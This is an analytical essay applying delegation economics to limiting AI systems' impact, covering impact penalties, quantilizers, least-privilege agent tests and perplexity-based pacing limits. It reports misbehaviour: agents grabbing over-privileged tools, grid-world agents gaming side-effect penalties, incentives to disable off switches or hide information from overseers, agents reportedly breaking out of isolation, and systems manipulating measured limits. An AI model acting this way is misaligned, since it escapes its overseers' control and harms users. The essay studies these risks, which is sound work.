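The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules require, so it has to choose which to visit. It may favour its friends, and choosing by lottery is one way to prevent this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with 960 plants. Half of them received extra inspections, which the regulator had to assign at random. According to J-PAL's summary of the project, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each plant in this group was to get at least one visit a year, with a 66% chance of another in each of the three remaining quarters. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were in the group.

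Inspections doubled, but compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* explains that the regulator often already knew about the worst polluters, which are the plants it usually penalises. An extra visit to a moderate polluter therefore posed little threat. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

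The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how the regulator chose them, so Duflo and colleagues used a model to separate the two effects. They estimate that the regulator visits half the plants less than once a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten visits. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model, whereas the experiment directly measured the small effect of the extra inspections.

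The regulator's information was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues find that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. But the regulator had a limited number of inspections to allocate, and this limit worked much like the quotas in Frankel's earlier work. A quota does not prevent favouritism, but the simulations suggest that the benefits of good targeting outweighed any harm from favouritism.

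### Why the results differ

The standard model can account for this pattern if it allows for an agent who knows the state only roughly. Let V be the variance of the state, and q the share of that variance that the agent's information removes. An agent with full discretion aims for its best estimate of the state plus its bias b, so the principal's loss is

(1 − q)V + b².

A fixed action leaves a loss of V, so full discretion is better only if qV is greater than b². For the investment manager with a $2 million bias, V is 0.083 and b² is 0.04, so she does better than a fixed budget only if her information removes more than 48% of the uncertainty.

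In practice, the alternative is often another decision maker. If an overseer with information q′ and bias b′ would decide instead, the agent should have discretion when

qV − b² > q′V − b′².

In the hiring firms, the alternative to the manager's discretion was an informative and unbiased test, so managers needed to know a good deal to improve on it by making exceptions. In Gujarat, the alternative was a lottery, which was unbiased but used no information, so even a poorly informed regulator could do better. In Punjab, the auditors had biases of their own. They could block purchases but did not do the buying themselves, so their bias added to the officers' bias instead of replacing it.

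The ally principle concerns only how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's. If an overseer enforces the limits, the overseer's preferences matter too. An organisation that restricts a biased agent by giving more power to a more biased overseer may increase its loss.

### Agents who know far more than their principals

The people in these studies knew things their organisations did not, but others could still judge the results of their decisions. Hoffman and colleagues could see how long workers stayed, Bandiera and colleagues could compare what two offices paid for the same paper, and Duflo and colleagues could measure pollution. If an agent's decisions were too complicated to judge even afterwards, a principal could not use Frankel's test, because nobody would know which marginal choices had turned out badly.

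The comparisons also required many agents who differed. Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers, some of whom made far more exceptions than others. A principal who relies on one very capable agent, or on many copies of it, doesn't have this variation to learn from. If every copy has the same bias, comparing them will not reveal it.

Bad decisions in the hiring and procurement studies also did little harm. A poor recruit left after a few weeks, and an officer who overpaid for stationery wasted a little public money. An average over 21,000 small purchases is good evidence about ordinary waste, but almost no evidence about an agent that nearly always behaves well and very rarely causes a disaster.

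The limits were also hard to get around. A hiring manager could ignore a test score but could not change it, and an officer in Punjab could not enlarge the cash fund. So these studies provide no evidence about agents capable enough to alter their limits.

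## What do the models imply for limiting an AI system's impact?

A budget limits only what an AI system spends. AI safety researchers have tried to limit something much broader, which is how much a system changes the world while it carries out a task. The delegation model applies to this problem if its terms have the following meanings:

- The action is the amount of change the system causes, with zero for doing nothing.
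- The state is the amount of change the task really requires.
- The bias is the system's pull towards more change than people want.

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's software. Some jobs require changing 2 files and others 90. The system has read the code, so it knows better than its manager how many files a job requires, but it always changes 20 too many. Before each job, the manager can limit how many files the system may change.

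The model fits this case well in some respects. The manager and the system both want larger changes when the job is larger, and the manager can set a limit in advance but can't retrain the system to want less.

The models fit less well in three other respects. First, change has no natural unit. A count of changed files is a poor guide to harm, because one file may hold the payroll records while a thousand others are temporary copies. Second, the system may not prefer change for its own sake. It is indifferent to anything its objective omits and may alter it a great deal for a tiny gain elsewhere, so its bias varies from job to job. Third, a single scale doesn't separate the changes the manager asked for from the rest. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe low impact as the "do nothing else" part of an instruction, but a cap on changed files restricts the requested task too.

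### Why the best limit is seldom zero

Suppose the right number of files is between 0 and 100, and the probability density falls in a straight line to zero at 100, so small jobs are more common than large ones. The table shows the manager's loss under different limits, on a scale where 1 stands for 100 files.

| Most files the system may change | Loss | Share of jobs in which it changes too few |
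|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.073 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.040 | 36% |
| 60 | 0.033 | 16% |
| 80 | 0.036 | 4% |
| No limit | 0.040 | 0% |

The best limit is 60 files, which makes the system less useful only for the 16% of jobs that require more. If a job requires 95, the system stops 35 short.

Forbidding all change causes more than four times as much loss as having no limit. A cap that binds in every job should equal the average change that jobs require, which is 33 files here. The best cap is never below that average, so a cap of zero is right only if no job requires any change.

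This calculation treats an excess and a shortfall of the same size as equally bad. For an AI system, an excess may be much worse. Suppose jobs of every size are equally likely and a squared excess counts k times as much as a squared shortfall. Raising a cap c slightly then does harm at the rate kb² and brings gains at the rate (1 − c)², so the best cap is

1 − b√k,

as long as this is at least b. For the maintenance system, the best cap is 80 files if k is 1, 60 if k is 4 and 20 if k is 16. For higher values of k the cap binds in every job, and the best one is 1/(1 + √k). Even if an excess counts a hundred times as much as a shortfall, the system should be free to change 9 files. Zero becomes the best limit only if the harm doesn't shrink with the size of the change, as it might not if altering a single file could shut down a hospital.

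The best cap rises as alignment improves, and it rises faster when mistakes are more serious. Halving the bias from 20 files to 10 raises the best cap from 80 to 90 files if k is 1, but from 60 to 80 if k is 4. Reducing uncertainty about the bias also raises the cap. If the bias has mean m and variance s², its average square, m² + s², replaces b², and the best cap is 1 − √(k(m² + s²)), as long as no possible bias exceeds that cap.

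### Comparing the world with and without the AI

An early attempt to define impact came from Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted a powerful AI system to remain safe even with a careless goal such as "make paperclips". Their system maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is a measure of its impact and μ is the weight on impact. This is an impact penalty. They put an upper bound on u so that the system can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous score.

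The baseline is a world in which nobody switched the system on. To make the comparison precise, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the switch-on signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The system then compares its forecasts for when the signal arrives and when it doesn't.

They suggest several ways to measure the difference. One is to track billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest change that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of values. They hope that no system could take over the world without disturbing some of these variables. Another measure is how much evidence a later investigator would need to tell whether the system had ever run. Because these measures rely on forecasts, they don't count effects that nobody could have predicted.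 If the system makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, its measured impact is still low.

The obvious way to choose μ is to start with a very high weight, which makes the system do nothing, and lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next reduction might take the system straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

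Suppose, for example, that a careful plan scores 5 on the task and has an impact of 2, while a drastic plan scores 10 and has an impact of 3. If μ, the penalty per unit of impact, is above 3.33, the system does nothing. If μ is any lower, it chooses the drastic plan, because 10 − 3μ is then greater than both zero and 5 − 2μ. No value of μ makes it choose the careful plan, but a cap of 2 on impact would. A penalty could make the system choose the careful plan only if the drastic plan's impact were above 4.

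This problem doesn't arise in the standard delegation model, because the action falls smoothly as the penalty rises, but it can when a system chooses among a few distinct plans, as AI systems often do.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider situations that call for a large action, such as deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact system will refuse to aim the laser that could deflect it. They propose using two systems, each of which supplies one coordinate and acts as if the other were switched off. Each expects the laser to miss and so regards its own answer as harmless, but the two answers together deflect the asteroid. This arrangement is like permitting a single option far above a cap. It helps only if the designer can foresee the emergency, and it fails if either system can detect that the other is running.

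### What counts as doing nothing?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what a system can no longer bring about. They define R(y; x) as how easily the system can get from situation y to situation x. It equals 1 if the system is already there and falls towards zero as the journey gets longer. The penalty is the average, over every possible situation x, of

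max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0).

Breaking a vase makes every situation in which that vase is intact unreachable, so it increases the penalty. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more situations and increases the penalty further. A simpler measure, based only on whether the system can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for one broken vase, so it doesn't deter the system from breaking the other ninety-nine.

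Krakovna and colleagues chose to penalize irreversible actions rather than ban them because some tasks require such actions. For example, a robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable weight on the penalty, the robot will break eggs for the large reward of an omelette but will not break a vase to save a few seconds.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. They compared three baselines in small grid worlds, using a simple learning agent:

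- **The starting situation.** In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the starting situation is out of reach, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** In another test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without it, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.
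- **What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This removes both incentives, provided the comparison also looks ahead to delayed effects.

A third test requires the agent to push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner. The table shows the results for the version of relative reachability that gives nearby situations more weight. A failure means a score of 0, where 1 is the best possible.

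| Test | Score with no penalty | Starting situation | Never acting | Skipping the latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.80 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | 0.98 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A badly chosen baseline can therefore be worse than no penalty at all. These results also somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. Someone deploying a real system would have no such measure for choosing the weight.

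Even the best of the three baselines can go wrong. If a system is driving a car on a winding road, skipping an action means a crash, and spilling coffee over the seats counts as having no impact compared with that. The delegation model avoids this problem by assuming that zero is a harmless action.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Alexander Turner and his co-authors replaced reachable situations with achievable goals. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*. It works as follows:

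1. The designer gives the system its task reward, R, and a set of other goals, which can be random.
2. The system learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each goal i. This is how well it could still achieve that goal if it took action a in situation s and pursued the goal from then on.
3. Before acting, it compares these values with the values for doing nothing, written ∅.
4. It then maximises its task reward minus a penalty for the total difference:

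R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Spilling paint on a factory floor makes many goals harder to achieve, including goals that have nothing to do with the system's task. Avoiding such actions will therefore probably protect the designer's true goal, even if the formula leaves it out. In the grid worlds, including five random goals in the formula was enough.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a system from disabling its off switch. A system that disables its switch gains ability, since it can achieve almost any goal better than one that is about to be shut down.

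Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds. AUP got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three and an agent with no penalty in two. But they attribute AUP's advantage over relative reachability mainly to its baseline and to penalising gains, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it does the same. A version of AUP that learned without a model of its surroundings failed the off-switch test because it could not account for the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

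The weight λ plays the same role as the penalty rate in the delegation model, where the best rate is twice the average bias. Turner and colleagues similarly describe λ as a rough measure of how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. In their tests, though, the agent's behavior changed abruptly as λ increased. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every other goal to zero and made the penalty exactly λ. Finishing therefore gave a net reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

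The method later worked in a much larger environment. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build or remove patterns in this game. The reward did not depend on the green patterns already on the grid, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

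| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Only one task shows the trade-off that delegation theory predicts. A penalty can't raise the task reward of an agent that already maximises it, so where the penalised agents earned higher rewards, the unpenalised agents had not learned to play perfectly. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided learning. They also tested the agents on the levels used for training, so the results give little evidence of how the agents would behave on unfamiliar levels.

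A cruder approach penalised the agent for every cell that differed from the starting grid. This agent caused fewer side effects on two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself, but earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, it usually earned nothing. Raising the penalty weight to five times its usual value made the AUP agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving altogether. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models by raising the weight after each violation and lowering it after safe actions, so that violations settle at a rate the user chooses.

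### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer limits an AI system without measuring impact. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the ones a person might take. The system ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

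The safety guarantee holds because restricting the choice to a tenth of the base distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely as before. Whatever harm each action does, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. If the choice is restricted to a fraction q, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose the plans a person might choose have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for one in 100,000, which has a value of -500 but looks best by the system's own measure.

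| Fraction q | Chance of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates the person) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.495 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | −4.0 |

A system that always picked the top-ranked plan would choose the disaster every time. The best fraction in this example is 10%. As with a cap, the best setting lies between no freedom and complete freedom, and it allows less freedom if disasters are more common or more harmful.

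The guarantee also makes the system less useful in a familiar way, because it limits rare good ideas as much as rare disasters. If an unusual situation calls for something that a person would do only one time in a thousand, a system with q at 10% will do it at most 1% of the time.

MIRI also warns that much depends on how the designer specifies the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly when the same system decides repeatedly. If a disaster requires ten particular steps, and the system chooses each step from the top 10%, the disaster can become ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

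The first three of these proposals are penalties, although a designer could turn any of their impact measures into a cap by setting a maximum. The fourth, the quantilizer, restricts how far the system's choices may depart from ordinary ones, rather than penalizing or capping impact. A cap would avoid the jump from no action to drastic action in the earlier example, but the designer would have to know how much measured impact was acceptable, which is hard to determine for quantities such as average reachability.

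### What happens to things the objective leaves out

Suppose the value of an online service is its speed score multiplied by its reliability score, and the company's servers can support at most 12 points across the two. The service starts with 2 points for speed and 8 for reliability, so its value is 16. The company tells an AI system to maximise speed and doesn't mention reliability.

The system first uses the two spare points, which raises the value to 32. It then moves points from reliability to speed. The value peaks at 36, when each score is 6, then falls to 20 when speed reaches 10 and to zero when speed reaches 12.

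Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern is very general. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. The features compete for resources. The theorem has two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every feature help to ensure this.
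- At least one feature that the objective leaves out can fall very low.

The system then eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided the missing feature can fall far enough. This happens whichever features the objective includes and however the system optimises them.

In the standard delegation model, an unrestricted agent overshoots by b and then stops. The system here keeps going as long as it can gain anything, so the loss from full discretion has no upper limit. This strengthens the case for some restriction, but again not for forbidding all change. In the online service, letting speed rise by at most 4 points would produce the best possible result, whereas allowing no change would leave the value at 16.

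Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine a system that must leave every unmentioned feature as it was. If its objective correctly values the features it does mention, every improvement it makes is real. In the online service example, the system would raise speed to 4 and leave reliability at 8, for a value of 32. The rule prevents disaster, but it also rules out the trade that would have raised the value to 36. If the servers had no spare capacity, the system could do nothing useful.

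Regular updates remove this drawback. At each step, the person names the feature on which extra resources would do the most good and the one on which they would do the least. The system trades one against the other, leaves everything else alone, and waits for new instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process leads to the best achievable outcome, provided the person can identify the right features each time and the system leaves the rest alone. They acknowledge that leaving the rest alone is difficult when the unmentioned features are numerous and unknown. Relative reachability and AUP are attempts to approximate it.

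They also find one case in which zero is the right answer. A company that plans for the worst case should switch a system off immediately if the system might sacrifice an enormous amount of reliability for a trivial gain in speed. To get a more useful result, they assume that the system never wastes resources, so whatever it takes from one feature goes to another.

### How far do AI agents exceed their tasks?

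Researchers now measure side effects in language-model agents, which act through tools such as email and databases. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task contained a trap that might lead the agent into a violation, such as contacting the wrong person or doing more than the user asked. The models committed violations in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The violation rate varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of their tasks, so a model's success rate is a poor guide to its side effects.

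Violations occurred in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, compared with 8.4% of runs with other traps. The delegation model fits ambiguous requests poorly because it assumes that the agent knows the state, whereas here the user knows what the task requires and the agent has to guess. A tighter limit reduces the damage from a wrong guess, but a clarifying question could prevent the mistake.

Other tests come closer to measuring bias. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) let 11 models choose among tools, some more powerful than the task required, and most of the models often picked one of those. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time.

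The models in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* also chose powerful tools more often after another tool had failed. Their bias therefore varies, whereas the simplest version of the delegation model assumes it is constant. A cap based on how an agent behaves when its tools work could be too loose when they keep failing.

### What do narrower permissions cost?

Computer security limits discretion through the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a program or person should have only the access needed for the job. But according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an AI agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them.

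Companies usually grant people access by role because nobody has time to reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) finds that setting permissions for each task is feasible for AI agents, since software can work out the necessary permissions from the text of the task. In delegation terms, the cap then varies with a rough measure of the state, so the company can set a higher cap for jobs that call for large changes. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. But the measure of the state can be wrong, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated request may lead the software to grant more access than the user intended.

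*PRISM* (2026) estimates which tools a task requires by removing tools and recording how the agent's chance of success changes. It then groups tasks into roles, each with its own permissions. The method cut the permissions for each role by 78.3%, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. The "blast radius", a measure of how far damage could spread, fell from 100% with full access to 15.9%. Measuring how much the restriction reduced success requires comparing the 78.2% with the same agents' success rate under full access.

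An average success rate can also hide the loss that delegation theory predicts. In the software example, a limit of 60 files is enough for 84% of jobs. A test made up of small jobs would show no loss, even though the limit would prevent the system from finishing the largest jobs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging restrictions, and recommends counting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

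Training can reduce the bias itself instead of limiting its effects. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, using a measure of how much unnecessary authority it exercised. On 500 new tasks, the share it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%, and the rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. Most of the improvement probably came from completing more tasks correctly, since these errors were already fairly rare before training. The figures come from one selected training run, but they show that an agent can become both more useful and more restrained, which a cap can't achieve because it only removes options.

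A gentler approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) rates each tool's power out of ten, such as 3 for a tool that can write data and 8 for one with administrator rights. The ratings resemble penalties, but nothing happens to an agent that ignores them. They can work only if the agent already cares about using less power, whereas withholding a permission works regardless.

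Limits built into a model by its vendor can have a different drawback. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) uses the term stacked delegation for cases where a company delegates decisions to an AI system within limits that the vendor has set and the company can't change. Park represents these limits as a maximum distance between the system's usual probabilities of recommending each option and its probabilities in a new context. If a system normally recommends the cautious option 90% of the time, making it favour the other option requires a distance of 0.51 on Park's scale. At 99.9%, the required distance is 2.76.

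Park tested four models on 20 two-option decisions. He compared versions of one model before and after alignment training and found that the training made it substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A company would notice this only in the unusual cases where the vendor's default was wrong for that company.

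## Which assumptions fail for capable AI systems?

The delegation model assumes that the principal can define what she is restricting and enforce the restriction. A firm that limits a manager's spending can do both, because it knows what counts as spending and its bank will refuse any payment above the limit. Someone who limits a capable AI system may be unable to do either. The model also assumes that the agent has settled preferences and can't change the state of the world, and that the principal keeps to the limits she sets.

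### Describing what the agent may do

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that nobody can write a complete reward function for an AI system, for much the same reasons that nobody writes a complete contract. Drafters can't think of every circumstance, covering the ones they do think of takes effort, and some things that matter can't be described or verified. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out exceptions that both sides assume, such as a hurricane destroying the crop. A list of permitted actions for an AI system has gaps for the same reasons.

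Agents neglect whatever the rules leave out, as the sham accounts at Wells Fargo showed, so a weaker reward for what the rules do cover can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which a fixed salary can suit teachers better than pay based on test scores. Similarly, a designer might reward a self-driving car only weakly for speed if cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward.

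Human contracts are incomplete, but they work because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around one in her path because she expects to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to work out what a community expects. Telling the robot to minimise its impact is no substitute, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. Nobody would care about it if the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, unless the vase were sacred to those patients.

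This is a good reply for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but a biased agent that understands a community's norms still has a reason to read every unclear case in its own favour. A principal who relies on the agent to fill the gaps has therefore given it discretion over them.

### Limits on a measured quantity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which is lower for better models. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI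 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, much as the best cap rises when uncertainty about the bias falls.

Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but sees three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

- **It ignores later training.** Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss figure than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability scale, against 149 for o3. The limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
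- **It is easy to game.** A developer could change its training so that the figure gets worse and the model doesn't, at almost no cost.
- **It may push developers towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of misalignment.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming the limit. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new way of dividing text into units was a trick or ordinary research. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because developers could amend it as loopholes were found.

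Much progress could bypass such a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that capabilities rose about half as fast among open-weight models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weight models. If this held for the leading developers, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

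In the standard model, a leak of this size does little harm. Suppose the manager with a $2 million bias can lease equipment, which doesn't count as investment, and this lets her recover half of the spending that her $8 million cap blocks. When the right investment is $7 million, she now spends $8.5 million instead of $8 million. But when the right investment is $10 million, she spends $10 million instead of $8 million. Overall, the harm and the benefit cancel out, and the loss is 0.029 with or without leasing.

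The result changes if the unmeasured route is more harmful than the measured one. Suppose each $1 million of leasing does headquarters additional harm equal to that of missing the right investment by about $1.6 million. The cap is then no better than full discretion. The harm could be far greater if an omitted feature can fall without limit, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Kaplan's third drawback is therefore more serious than his first. A limit may still be useful if it misses half of all progress, but it may not be if it diverts progress into a more dangerous channel.

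### Keeping the agent inside the limit

A delegation set restricts an agent only if the agent can't act outside it. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a separate case in which the company paused internal access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

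The standard model can include an agent that breaks its limits, if doing so has some downside for the agent. For example, the manager might ignore her spending cap whenever it is more than $2 million below what she wants to spend, and then spend as much as she likes.

| Cap | Loss | Share of states in which she breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.035 | 0% |
| $8 million | 0.035 | 20% |
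| $5 million | 0.035 | 50% |

Tightening the cap achieves nothing here. The cap restrains her over a $2 million range wherever headquarters sets it, and she breaks it above that range. If breaking a limit does any harm in itself, the $10 million cap is the best of the three.

With the same deterrent, a more biased manager needs a looser cap, which reverses the ally principle. The tightest cap that always holds is $9 million for a bias of $1 million, $10 million for a bias of $2 million and $11 million for a bias of $3 million. Delegating to the most biased of these managers is barely better than fixing the budget, with a loss of 0.081 compared with 0.083. For the usual cap of 1 − b to hold in every state, the deterrent must be at least 4b², so doubling the bias quadruples the deterrent needed.

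One response is to make breaches impossible instead of deterring them, for example by withholding the credentials they would require. This works until the system finds another way to breach its limits, and more capable systems find more ways. Reducing the system's bias through training is more reliable where it succeeds, because the system then has less to gain from a breach.

Human oversight also helps, but it depends on information that the system may control. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to this problem. A person with the right to switch a system off can't use that right well without knowing what the system is doing, so a strategic system has a reason to withhold that information.

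### An agent that changes the state

Delegation models usually treat the state as a fact that the agent discovers. *Delegation with Endogenous States* (Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, 2024) lets the agent influence the state through effort that the principal can't see. In one of its examples, a manager opens a new branch, finds customers and then decides how many people to employ. She and the chief executive agree that staff numbers should match customer numbers, but only she has to put in the effort to find customers.

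Suppose a branch should have between 0 and 100 employees if its manager makes no effort, and between 10 and 110 if she works hard. If she can hire as she likes, she gains nothing from hard work, because she can match her staff to any number of customers. If she must hire at least 20 people, she expects a loss from overstaffing of 0.0027 without effort and 0.0003 with it. She will work hard if the burden of the effort is smaller than the difference between these losses.

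As in Szalay's model, a limit can therefore help even if the agent has no bias. Gerardi and colleagues find that the best limit depends on what effort does to the possible states:

- If effort raises them, the principal should set a floor.
- If it lowers them, she should set a ceiling.
- If it makes extreme states less likely, she should set both.
- If it makes extreme states more likely, she should leave a gap in the middle.

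They also find that a principal who wants more effort should sometimes allow more discretion, because the agent's incentives depend on both the limit and the range of possible states.

An AI system may respond to a limit by changing the state in ways nobody intended. A software maintenance system allowed to change at most 60 files has a reason to keep jobs small. It could do this by organising the code well or by talking users out of ambitious requests.

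Limits that depend on a measurement are especially vulnerable to a system that can manipulate it. In the earlier example of a company that buys computing capacity, separate caps for busy and quiet periods reduced the loss from 0.029 to 0.019. If the system can make every period look busy, it always gets the looser cap, and the loss returns to 0.029. The company can tie the cap to something the system can't influence, but this becomes harder as the system runs more of the business.

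### A principal who loosens her limits

In the standard model, the principal is tempted to tighten a limit once the agent's request has revealed the state. Competition instead tempts a company to loosen its AI system's limits, because the company keeps the benefits while other companies bear part of the harm.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which this kind of harm spreads. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to a task their owners don't value, such as passing tests without doing the intended work. The more capacity the agents divert, the more likely a loss that hits every firm. Two forces then compete:

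1. Diversion leaves fewer useful AI services, so firms want less labour and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable, which discourages diversion because the agents also value profit.
2. A higher risk of the common loss reduces expected profits but not the agents' test scores, which encourages diversion.

If the second force is strong enough, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Each firm ignores its own effect on the common risk, so under Pinter's conditions firms in a one-sector economy invest too much in AI capacity. But he also constructs a two-sector example in which one sector invests too little.

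Pinter models how much capacity firms install, but the same externality affects how tightly they limit it. In the software maintenance example, a company that counts only its own losses might allow 80 files, while the best cap for everyone is 60 if including harm to others quadruples the loss from a squared excess. If only one company adopts the cap of 60, it gives up useful work while its competitors keep the advantage of a looser limit.

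Pachocki accepts that individual restraint is not enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports his hope that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that he wants such commitments to become mandatory, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Pinter's results support coordination, because a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification can raise welfare. But if all firms simply spend more on verifying what their AI agents do, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the benefit.

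Even a shared limit may become harder to keep over time. Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods that they couldn't fully use. A company that broke the limit could then catch up very quickly, so the temptation to break it would grow. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on training methods. They still think a delay is worthwhile, unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time prevents.

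### Preferences that shift

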